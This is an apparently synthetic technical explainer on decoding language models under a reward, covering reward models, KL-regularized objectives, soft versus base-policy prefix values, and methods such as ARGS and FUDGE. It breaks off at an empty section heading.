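# Short-horizon scoring and long-run value in language model decoding

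## Generating text token by token when the reward comes at the end

A large language model takes a piece of text and calculates how probable each possible next token, or fragment of text, is. To generate a response, a computer repeatedly runs the model, picks a token and appends it to the text. Decoding is the procedure for picking the tokens. People usually care about a property of the whole response, such as whether an answer is right or a program runs, and the first few words rarely settle this. A decoding method must still choose those words by some score, and a score that ignores how the text will continue can favor an opening that leads to a bad response.

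### Tokens and the ways to choose them

Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). For each token in the vocabulary, the model computes a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

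Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the base model, the frozen language model whose output a decoding method steers. The probability of a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The prefix is the prompt followed by these tokens. A response ends when decoding selects an end-of-sequence token.

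Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast, but it can miss the most probable response. Suppose a response can begin with "The" (probability 0.6) or "A" (0.4), and the most probable continuation has probability 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding starts with "The" and reaches a response with probability 0.18, missing the one that starts with "A" and has probability 0.36.

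Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial responses at each step. With a beam of width $k$, it extends each of the $k$ partial responses by every token in the vocabulary and keeps the $k$ most probable results. A width of two would have found the better path above, but no fixed width works in every case. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), finds beam search well suited to translation and summarization, where the length of the output is fairly predictable, and less suited to dialogue and stories. In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to be bland and repetitive.

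Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ points out that this local procedure yields an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole responses, so sampling is not short-sighted in the way greedy decoding is. Its weakness is the long tail of unlikely tokens. If implausible tokens hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a response of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the response is conditioned on that mistake. Practitioners therefore sharpen the distribution by dividing the logits by a temperature below one, or they sample only from the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set whose probabilities reach a threshold $p$ (top-p). These adjustments use only the model's own probabilities, without a separate measure of whether the response will be good.

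### A reward learned from comparisons

That measure often comes from a reward model, which gives a response a numerical score $r(x,y)$. People find it hard to grade responses on a consistent scale and easier to say which of two they prefer, so developers collect comparisons. The base model generates two responses to a prompt, and a labeler marks one as the winner, $y_w$, and the other as the loser, $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the difference in scores into a probability of winning:

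$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then makes the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss, in the form given by Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons. If the reward model scores both responses equally, the pair contributes a loss of 0.69. If it puts the winner two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the loser two points ahead, the loss rises to 2.13. Developers usually build the reward model from the base model itself and add one linear layer on top that outputs a single number.

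The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The comparisons are also between complete responses, so the loss does not directly constrain the score the model gives to an unfinished one.

A reward can come from preferences, but it can also be a test of whether a mathematical answer is correct, or simply a measure of length. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the logarithm of response length as one of its test rewards.

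### Decoding as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choices whose payoff may come late, supplies the standard way to describe this situation. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q\**, set it out as a decision process over tokens. The state is the prefix. The action is the next token. The transition is simply to append the chosen token, with no chance involved. The reward at each step is

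$$R(x, y_{\le t}) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y_t \text{ is not the end-of-sequence token} \\ r(x, y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the end-of-sequence token} \end{cases}$$

A 300-token response receives a reward of zero after each of its first 299 tokens and a score after the last. A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given the prefix, so the base model is a policy.

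Appending a token is deterministic, so once the prompt and the reward are fixed, all the uncertainty about the ending comes from the tokens still to be chosen. The value of a prefix therefore depends on the policy that will complete it.

Maximizing the reward alone would be a mistake, since a reward model is only an approximation to what people want and a determined search will find text that exploits its errors. The usual remedy is a penalty on departures from the base model:

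$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses to which the base model assigns low probability. The number $\eta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Mudgal and colleagues justify the penalty on practical grounds, since a policy that drifts far from the base model is likely to get worse in other respects. In their experiments with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, they concentrated on divergences below 10 because policies above that show significant signs of overfitting.

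This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\eta}\right)$$

The solution reweights the base model's responses by their rewards. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 7.4 when $\eta = 0.5$, but by only about 1.2 when $\eta = 5$. The constant $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is hard to compute because it requires adding up every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of just 20 tokens. The formula also assigns probabilities to finished texts, while a decoder has to choose the next token.

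### Steering a frozen model

One way around the difficulty is to fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights until it generates high-reward responses by itself. Chakraborty and colleagues give two reasons to seek an alternative. Fine-tuning requires gradient updates across billions of parameters, and outsiders cannot fine-tune many strong models because the owners release only limited access, such as the logits. Xu and colleagues add that fine-tuning fixes one set of preferences in the weights, so a developer who wants a different balance of, say, helpfulness and harmlessness has to train again. A decoding-time method can change the balance from one request to the next.

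The flexibility of steering requires extra computation for every response, whereas a fine-tuned model needs no more than the original. Steering by sampling also can do no better than the candidates the base model is able to generate, as *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) notes.

The simplest steering method, best-of-N, generates $N$ complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It scores only finished text, but it has to generate $N$ responses to deliver one. Token-level methods intervene earlier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives their common form, in which each candidate token receives its base-model log-probability plus a weighted score $s$ of the text that would result:

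$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, s(x, y_{\le t})$$

Sampling in proportion to the exponential of this sum tilts the base model toward high-scoring prefixes, and the weight $w$ corresponds to $1/\eta$. The methods differ mainly in what they use for $s$.

### A good opening with a bad ending

In an invented example, the prompt is "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" The base model might open with "Certainly! It arrives at", which is polite and direct. The next token then has to be a time, though the model hasn't worked anything out yet, and the answer is often "12:05". The model could instead open with "First add the two hours", which sounds plodding but leads to 11:40 and then to the correct 12:15. The final reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each opening counts as a single choice.

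| Opening | Base-model probability | Score of the text so far | Expected reward of the finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly! It arrives at" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "First add the two hours" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A decoder could use any of these columns to choose an opening. The next-token probability measures how typical the opening is of the model's writing. The score of the text so far measures how good the opening looks on its own. The expected reward of the finished text measures how good texts that begin with the opening tend to be, and it is the only column in which the second opening scores best.

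On its own, the base model answers correctly 54 percent of the time. Suppose we add a score with weight $w = 2$ at the opening and let the base model write the rest. If the score is the expected final reward, the decoder picks the second opening 69 percent of the time and accuracy rises to 71 percent. If it is the score of the text so far, the decoder picks the second opening only 27 percent of the time and accuracy drops to 46 percent, which is worse than no steering. These results depend entirely on the invented numbers. Where quality shows early and persists, as politeness often does, the two scores would agree, and the score of the text so far would be enough and easier to compute.

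Chakraborty and colleagues give a real example of the failure. ARGS, a method that applies a reward model to the unfinished text, was asked for JavaScript code to convert the decimal number 31 to binary and produced a numbered list of conversion exercises. Each item looks relevant to the request, but the portion shown contains no code. The example was chosen to promote a competing method, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

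### Before large language models

He, Lu and colleagues (2017) raised the same problem in machine translation, objecting in *Decoding with Value Networks for Neural Machine Translation* that beam search looks only one step ahead. They borrowed their solution from AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that judged positions partly by a learned prediction of who would win. Their value network takes the source sentence, the translation so far and a candidate word, and predicts the BLEU score the translation will get once the translation model completes it. BLEU measures overlap with a human reference translation. The decoder combines the predicted score with the word's probability under the translation model.

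He et al. reported significant gains on several translation tasks. The reviews of the submitted version, published by NIPS (2017), were divided. One reviewer considered the baselines sound. Another put them about five BLEU points below the best systems of the time, and read one of the graphs as showing that translations improved as the predicted value received less weight. A third asked why the network learned the average BLEU of the possible completions when the best achievable BLEU seemed the natural measure of a word's value. Whether to average over completions or take the best one remains an open choice, and it affects which token is selected.

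Wang, Bai and colleagues called this fault "myopic bias" in dialogue generation, and also trained a network to predict the future reward of a partial response (*A Prospective-Performance Network to Alleviate Myopia in Beam Search for Response Generation*). *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (2021) found that predicting a translation's eventual score is harder to learn than predicting its next token. This is probably because the score depends on a reference translation that the network is not given, and inferring that reference would mean solving the translation problem itself. A "cheating" network given the missing information performed well.

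Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, replaced the translation score with any yes-or-no attribute $a$ of the finished text, such as formality. Leaving the prompt aside, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, a) \propto P(a \mid y_{\le t})\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The base model already supplies the last factor. To estimate the other, Yang and Klein trained a small classifier on prefixes, labeling each one according to the completed text it came from. A prefix with no formal language still counts as a positive example if the completed text is formal. The classifier learns to predict whether the completed text will have the attribute, whereas earlier methods tested whether the text so far already had it.

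Yang and Klein's clearest test of FUDGE was completing rhyming couplets. Given the first line of one of 154 couplets by Shakespeare, GPT2-Medium had to produce a second line of ten syllables in iambic meter that rhymed and ended a sentence. In one case, the line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, the system could have written "clear" and rhymed too early, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. FUDGE met all the conditions in 44 percent of cases, against 21 percent for a fine-tuned GPT2-Medium and none for the unmodified model. PPLM, an earlier steering method that optimizes for the attribute at the next step, also scored zero, but Yang and Klein attribute this to its weak meter and rhyme predictors, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of looking ahead. The constraint also made the text somewhat less fluent, lowering an automatic grammaticality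 score from 0.52 to 0.44.

A classifier of this kind estimates the average of a reward that is either 0 or 1, so the same training method extends easily to other numerical rewards. Mudgal and colleagues later trained a prefix scorer this way. They proved that, under regularity conditions and with training responses drawn from the base model, training converges to a stationary point of the loss one would use if one knew the true expected final reward of every prefix.

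## What a partial response is worth

In the train example, the base model wrote everything after the opening. It reached a correct answer 30 percent of the time after "Certainly! It arrives at" and 90 percent of the time after "First add the two hours". If the decoder instead continued to intervene after the opening, reweighting the completions by $\exp(r/\eta)$ with $\eta = 0.5$, the success rates would rise to 76 and 99 percent, and the choice of opening would matter much less. Assigning a value to a prefix therefore requires an assumption about how the decoding method will choose the later tokens.

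### Three values for the same prefix

The simplest assumption is that the base model finishes the text unaided. The base-policy value is the average final reward in that case:

$$V_{\text{base}}(x,y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]$$

The best-case value is the highest final reward that any completion can reach:

$$V_{\max}(x,y_{\le t}) = \max_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ y_{\le t}} r(x,y)$$

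The soft value lies between them and depends on the strength of the KL penalty:

$$V_{\eta}(x,y_{\le t}) = \eta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(r(x,y)/\eta\big)\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]$$

One can estimate the soft value by sampling many completions from the base model, dividing each reward by $\eta$, exponentiating, averaging the results, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\eta$. The exponential gives high rewards more weight than low ones. With $\eta = 0.5$, "Certainly! It arrives at" has a base-policy value of 0.3, a soft value of 0.54 and a best-case value of 1. For "First add the two hours", the same three values are 0.9, 0.95 and 1.

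*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the soft value approaches the base-policy value as $\eta$ grows without limit and the best-case value as $\eta$ shrinks to zero. When $\eta$ is large, the soft value is roughly the base-policy value plus the variance of the reward divided by $2\eta$. Variance raises the soft value because a decoder that can steer later tokens can favor better completions. If every completion earns the same reward, steering gains nothing and the three values are equal.

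The base-policy value is the right score for a decoder that chooses one token and then lets the base model finish the response. At each prefix, Mudgal and colleagues look for the next-token distribution that maximizes the expected rise in this value minus a KL penalty on that one token. They call this "more restrictive" than penalizing the whole response, but they judge their method by its reward and its divergence over the whole response.

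The best-case value suits a search that optimizes only for reward and can actually find the best completion. One reviewer of the 2017 translation paper wanted such a value, the best achievable BLEU. But a language model's softmax gives every token some probability, so nearly any opening has a continuation that corrects it, as in "Certainly! It arrives at 12:05. No, that is wrong, it arrives at 12:15." Best-case values therefore tend to be nearly equal across openings, however unlikely the correction is.

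The soft value serves the previous section's goal of maximizing expected reward minus $\eta$ times the KL divergence of the whole response.

### From the whole response to the next token

The exact solution to that goal, $\pi^*$, multiplies the base model's probability of each finished response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\eta)$ and divides by the constant $Z(x)$. To turn it into a rule for the next token, work out how often responses drawn from $\pi^*$ begin with a given prefix, by adding up the probabilities of all responses that begin that way. The base model's probability of the prefix is a common factor in every term, and what remains is an average over the base model's completions:

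$$\pi^*(y_{\le t}\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\eta)\mid x,y_{\le t}\big]$$

By the definition of the soft value, the average equals $\exp(V_\eta(x,y_{\le t})/\eta)$. The probability of the next token is the probability of the longer prefix divided by that of the shorter one. The constant $Z(x)$ drops out of the division, which leaves

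$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V_\eta(x,y_{\le t}) - V_\eta(x,y_{<t})}{\eta}\right)$$

Reinforcement learning uses the letter $Q$ for the value of taking an action in a state. Here, appending a token leads to a known new prefix and earns nothing until the end, so $Q(x,y_{<t},y_t)$ is just the soft value of the prefix with the token added. The soft value of the old prefix is the same for every candidate token, so the rule shortens to

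$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(x,y_{<t},y_t)}{\eta}\right)$$

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, rearrange the longer version to show that $\eta$ times the log-ratio of the steered probability to the base probability equals the change in soft value. When $\eta = 0.5$, a token that raises the soft value by 0.35 becomes about twice as likely as it was under the base model. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt adds that amount to every soft value and changes no token probability. This is convenient for reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores have no fixed zero.

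The same rule comes out of working backward from the last token. Take any prefix, let $Q(z)$ be the score of adding token $z$, and let $C = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\exp(Q(z)/\eta)$. For any next-token distribution $\pi$,

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,Q(z) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \eta\log C - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi), \qquad \hat\pi(z) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\exp(Q(z)/\eta)}{C}$$

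A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best choice is $\hat\pi$ and the best total is $\eta\log C$. At the last token, $Q$ is the final reward, and $\eta\log C$ is the soft value of the prefix before that token. That value then serves as $Q$ one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt. *PITA* (2025) gives this proof by induction.

The backward argument also shows that a soft value is the highest expected reward, net of later KL penalties, that a decoder can reach from the prefix (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*). The formula for this value, however, involves only completions by the base model. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to calculate the soft value for any $\eta$ without first finding the optimal policy, once the distribution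 of rewards that the base model earns from the prefix is known.

This shortcut requires deterministic transitions. If a response stops halfway for a reply from the user, the decoder doesn't control that reply, so the value at that point should be a plain average over possible replies. Averaging exponentials instead would treat the decoder as if it could select the replies that lead to higher value.

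### When the normalizing constants cancel

Dividing by a sum at every token looks harmless, but it can change the distribution over whole responses. Suppose a decoder uses some other score $u$ in place of the soft value, with $u$ equal to the true reward once the response is finished. At each prefix, it divides by

$$C(x,y_{<t}) = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\big(u(x,y_{<t},z)/\eta\big)$$

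Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\eta)}{C(x)}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{\exp\!\big(u(x,y_{\le t})/\eta\big)}{C(x,y_{\le t})}$$

The part before the product sign is what the decoder should be sampling from. The product contains one extra factor for each intermediate prefix. These factors all equal one when

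$$\exp\!\big(u(x,y_{\le t})/\eta\big) = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\exp\!\big(u(x,y_{\le t},z)/\eta\big)$$

This is the consistency condition, which requires the score of a prefix to agree with the scores of the prefixes one token longer. Soft values satisfy it by construction. Each normalizing constant then cancels with the exponentiated value of its prefix, leaving only $C(x)$, which equals $Z(x)$. Zhao and colleagues state a slightly looser condition. The two sides may differ by a constant factor if it is the same for all prefixes of a given length, because a factor that every response shares has no effect.

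When the condition fails, the decoder favors some responses for reasons unrelated to their reward. The ratio $C(x,y_{\le t})/\exp(u(x,y_{\le t})/\eta)$ measures this distortion. It equals the weight that Zhao and colleagues attach to a partial text in sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many partial texts in parallel and copies those with high weights.

Base-policy values satisfy a different condition. The value of a prefix is the plain average of the values one token later, with no exponentials. They are therefore exact for a rule that multiplies the base probability by the value itself:

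$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\frac{V_{\text{base}}(x,y_{\le t})}{V_{\text{base}}(x,y_{<t})}$$

These ratios cancel when multiplied along a response, leaving $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)/V_{\text{base}}(x)$, which is a proper distribution whenever rewards are nonnegative and not all zero. FUDGE works this way. With a reward of 1 for formal text and 0 for anything else, the rule samples exactly from the base model's formal responses. Putting the same value inside an exponential prevents this cancellation. Zhao and colleagues point out that it is then unclear whether choosing tokens this way samples responses from any natural target distribution.

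Rafailov and colleagues use a related fact about the timing of rewards. If $\Phi$ is any function of the prefix that is zero for finished responses, adding each token's change in $\Phi$ to its reward shifts the response's total reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The optimal policy therefore stays the same, but the choices of a decoder that looks only a few tokens ahead can change greatly. If $\Phi$ is the soft value of every unfinished prefix, each token's reward becomes the change in soft value, and a decoder that looks only at the next token's reward would follow the exact rule.

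### The two-branch tree

Zhou and colleagues use a small example to show how far base-policy guidance can fall short of the exact rule. A response begins with a choice between a left and a right branch. Every ending on the left is worth 0.1. The right branch has one more choice, where the base model picks an ending worth 1 with probability 0.05 and an ending worth 0 with probability 0.95.

Let the base model pick each branch half the time, and let $\eta = 0.1$. The left branch is worth 0.1 by any measure. On the right, the base-policy value is 0.05 and the soft value is

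$$0.1 \times \log\big(0.05\,e^{10} + 0.95\big) \approx 0.70$$

A decoder that uses base-policy values goes left with probability $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0.5})$, or about 62 percent. If it goes right, it then picks the ending worth 1 about 99.9 percent of the time, as the exact rule does, because the endings there are complete and their values are their rewards. Overall, its average reward is about 0.44. The exact rule goes left about 0.25 percent of the time and earns about 0.997.

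The base-policy value of 0.05 accurately forecasts what the base model would earn on the right, but it is a poor guide here because the decoder will steer the second choice too, and can turn a 5 percent chance into near certainty. The soft value accounts for this steering. The expected reward on the right is 0.999 under steering, and subtracting the penalty of 0.299 for steering that hard leaves 0.70. Zhao and colleagues describe the mismatch in terms of the penalty. Base-policy guidance applies a finite $\eta$ to the current token but scores the token as though $\eta$ were infinite from then on.

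The consistency condition shows the same problem. At the right branch, the exponentiated base-policy value is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, while the normalizing constant for the second choice is about 1,102. This makes every response on the right about 670 times less likely, relative to those on the left, than it is under the exact distribution.

Weakening the penalty makes base-policy guidance perform worse. Zhou and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that, in the limit as $\eta$ approaches zero, base-policy guidance always goes left, for a reward of 0.1, while the exact rule always goes right, for a reward of 1. At $\eta = 0.02$, base-policy guidance already goes left 92 percent of the time, and its average reward is only 0.17. Someone who responded to disappointing rewards by strengthening the guidance would therefore lower them further.

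In their Theorem 4.2, they state that divergence from the base model approaches $\log(1/p_L)$ under base-policy guidance and $\log(1/p_R)$ under the exact rule, where $p_L$ and $p_R$ are the base model's probabilities of going left and right. They conclude that base-policy guidance does worse on both reward and divergence when $p_L$ is much smaller than $p_R$. But the figure for the exact rule counts only the choice of branch. The rule also has to pick the ending that the base model picks 5 percent of the time, so its divergence over the whole response approaches $\log(20/p_R)$. With equally likely branches, that is 3.69, against 0.69 for base-policy guidance, so the exact rule gets its higher reward by moving further from the base model. It has both higher reward and lower divergence only if the base model goes left less than about 4.8 percent of the time.

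The value of $\eta$ can also change which branch is better. At $\eta = 1$, the soft value of the right branch is only about 0.08, below the 0.1 on the left. The penalty is now too large to steer thoroughly toward the rare ending. The exact rule picks that ending 12.5 percent of the time, and the penalty cancels more than half of the gain from steering. The two branches have equal soft values at $\eta \approx 0.73$. A ranking of prefixes that ignores $\eta$ therefore can't be right for every setting.

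This reversal can occur only if the reward has more than two levels. If every response earns 0 or 1, a prefix with success probability $p$ has the soft value $\eta\log(1-p+p\,e^{1/\eta})$, which increases with $p$. Base-policy and soft values therefore rank prefixes in the same order, so the failure in Theorem 4.1 can't occur when the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct.

Base-policy guidance can still steer much too strongly or too weakly. With $\eta = 0.1$ and two openings that succeed 90 and 30 percent of the time, the exact rule multiplies the odds of the better one by 3, but base-policy guidance multiplies them by about 400. With success rates of 5 and 1 percent, the exact rule multiplies the odds by 5 and base-policy guidance by only 1.5. Steering too strongly is a plausible reason why Zhou and colleagues measured larger divergences for base-policy guidance on mathematics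 problems.

### Penalizing one token or the whole response

A penalty on the whole response and a penalty on each token may sound like different things, but the first is a sum of the second. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) sets out the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

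The prefixes on the right come from the steered policy $\pi$. An early token therefore affects the total both through its own term and by determining which prefixes and penalties come later. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) separates these two effects in the gradient of the whole-response divergence. A method that penalizes only the current token's distribution leaves out the effect on later penalties.

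Chakraborty and colleagues leave the KL penalty on later tokens out of their decoding objective. Their $Q^*$ is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve after a given token. They then choose the next-token distribution that maximizes the expected $Q^*$ minus a KL penalty on that token alone. The solution is again $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times an exponential, but the exponent contains $V_{\max}$ where the exact rule has $V_\eta$. In the tree at $\eta = 0.1$, omitting the later penalty raises the value of the right branch from 0.70 to 1.

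The table compares the three scores on the tree with equally likely branches. The exact rule maximizes "Net", which is the expected reward minus $\eta$ times the whole-response divergence.

| Value used to choose the branch | Goes left, η = 0.1 | Reward | Net | Goes left, η = 1 | Reward | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model alone) | 50% | 0.075 | 0.075 | 50% | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Base-policy value | 62% | 0.44 | 0.32 | 51% | 0.112 | 0.091 |
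| Soft value | 0.25% | 0.997 | 0.631 | 50% | 0.112 | 0.091 |
| Best-case value | 0.01% | 0.999 | 0.631 | 29% | 0.118 | −0.004 |

With the weak penalty, the best-case value performs almost exactly as well as the soft value, and the base-policy value performs far worse. With the strong penalty, the reverse is true. The best-case value then sends the decoder to the right 71 percent of the time, toward an ending it usually fails to pick because the penalty at the second choice is too strong. It gets slightly more reward than the exact rule, but its net result is worse than that of the unmodified base model.

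If its values are accurate, base-policy guidance does at least as well on average as the base model, even after the penalty is subtracted from its reward. The method of Mudgal and colleagues can always leave the next-token distribution unchanged, which brings no expected gain and no penalty, so it changes the distribution only when the expected gain is at least as large as the penalty. Over a whole response, the gains add up to the final reward minus the base-policy value of the prompt, and that value is the base model's average reward. This guarantee makes the base-policy value a cautious choice when the right strength for the penalty is uncertain, though it may give up a great deal of reward.

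Papers don't always make clear which value they use. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) starts by limiting the policy's divergence, then uses the exponential rule with a $Q^*$ it describes as the expected future reward. If the limit applies to whole responses, the rule solves the stated problem only when $Q^*$ is the soft value, which already has the later penalties subtracted.

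## Scoring unfinished text with a reward model trained on finished text

A developer who wants to steer a language model usually has a reward model trained on complete responses but no estimate of a prefix's soft value. The easiest option is to score the unfinished text with the reward model and use that score as the value estimate. This works only if a model trained to compare finished responses also gives sensible scores to unfinished ones.

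### ARGS, one token at a time

ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) is the simplest method for scoring unfinished text with a reward model trained on finished text. At each step, it takes the $k$ tokens with the highest base-model probability, appends each one to the prefix, and runs the reward model on each result. It then multiplies each reward by a weight $w$ and adds it to the token's log-probability. The greedy version chooses the token with the highest total. With $w = 1.5$, a token whose reward is 0.6 higher than another's has the higher total even if the other token is up to about 2.5 times as probable. The stochastic version samples among the $k$ tokens in proportion to the exponential of the total divided by a temperature. ARGS adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the process. Some implementations, including the ARGS baseline in *Gradient-Guided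 Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), use the raw logit instead of the log-probability. This doesn't affect the choice of token, because the two differ by the same amount for every candidate.

For their main experiment, Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. They built the reward model from the same network, and its scores matched the human choice on 74.58 percent of validation pairs. With $k = 10$, $w = 1.5$ and at most 128 new tokens, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56 percent over greedy decoding. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the ARGS response at least as good as the greedy one 64.33 percent of the time. On a second dataset, ARGS with the smaller OPT-1.3B reached an average reward of 5.98, compared with 5.88 for a model fine-tuned with PPO, a standard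 reinforcement learning algorithm.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The same reward model guided the decoding and measured the average reward. A percentage gain also means little for a score without a fixed zero. ARGS averaged 6.87, which implies about 5.75 for greedy decoding, and adding 10 to every score would shrink the gain to about 7 percent. GPT-4's verdicts don't have this problem, but ties count in favor of ARGS. Against top-k sampling, ARGS won or tied 54.33 percent of the time, which is compatible with no advantage.

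As Khanov and colleagues increased $w$, the average reward rose to a peak and then fell. They suggest that a large weight may favor short-term rewards. Under the exact sampling rule, the average final reward never falls as the weight rises, because its rate of increase equals the variance of the reward, which is never negative. The comparison is imperfect because ARGS took the top-scoring token instead of sampling. Still, the fall is what one would expect if the score of the text so far were a poor guide to the score of the finished text.

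### What the training loss leaves undetermined

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) state in Theorem 1 of *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete responses can minimize the Bradley-Terry loss and still give a prefix any score.

Their proof writes the score of a prefix as the sum of contributions from its tokens. Training determines the total for a complete response, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. For example, a three-token response with a final reward of 3 could have contributions of 1, 1 and 1, giving scores of 1, 2 and 3 after each token. It could equally have contributions of 5, −4 and 2, giving scores of 5, 1 and 3. The loss is the same in both cases, but a decoder that used the score after one token would treat the opening very differently.

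Rashid and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the last token receives the whole reward and every prefix scores zero. The reward term then adds nothing to any candidate's score, so the decoder follows the base model until the last token.

If the decoder can stop at any point, the reward affects only when it stops. The end-of-sequence token completes the response and earns $r(x,y)$, while every other candidate token earns zero. With $w = 1.5$, a final reward of 2 multiplies the odds of stopping by about 20, and a final reward of −2 divides them by the same factor. Adding a constant to the score of every finished response leaves the reward model's training loss unchanged, but it can turn one case into the other.

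The theorem shows that arbitrary prefix scores are possible, but not that trained networks produce them. The same reasoning would apply to any complete response outside the training set, since the loss on a finite set of comparisons doesn't constrain its score either. But reward models rank unfamiliar complete responses well above chance, because the same weights compute every score and what the model learns from some texts carries over to others. A network that has learned to give insults low scores could well do the same when the response is unfinished.

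A reward model trained on finished text may, however, score unfinished text unreliably. A transformer can draw on the entire response at the last token, so it does not need to keep a running score. Training optimizes only its final score, and the training data rarely includes text that stops mid-sentence.

Rashid and colleagues' own experiments don't fit the extreme case. On summaries of Reddit posts by GPT2-large, ARGS averaged a reward of 1.57 over 100 samples, against −0.11 for top-k sampling. Part of the gap may arise because ARGS chose tokens greedily while the baseline sampled them, but the prefix scores probably carried some information. On dialogues by Llama-2-7B, ARGS averaged −0.97 and top-k sampling −1.42, with standard errors of about 0.2 each, so that difference could be chance. A reward model given further training on prefixes did better than ARGS on the summaries but no better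 on the dialogues when both chose greedily.

### Accuracy at the half-way point

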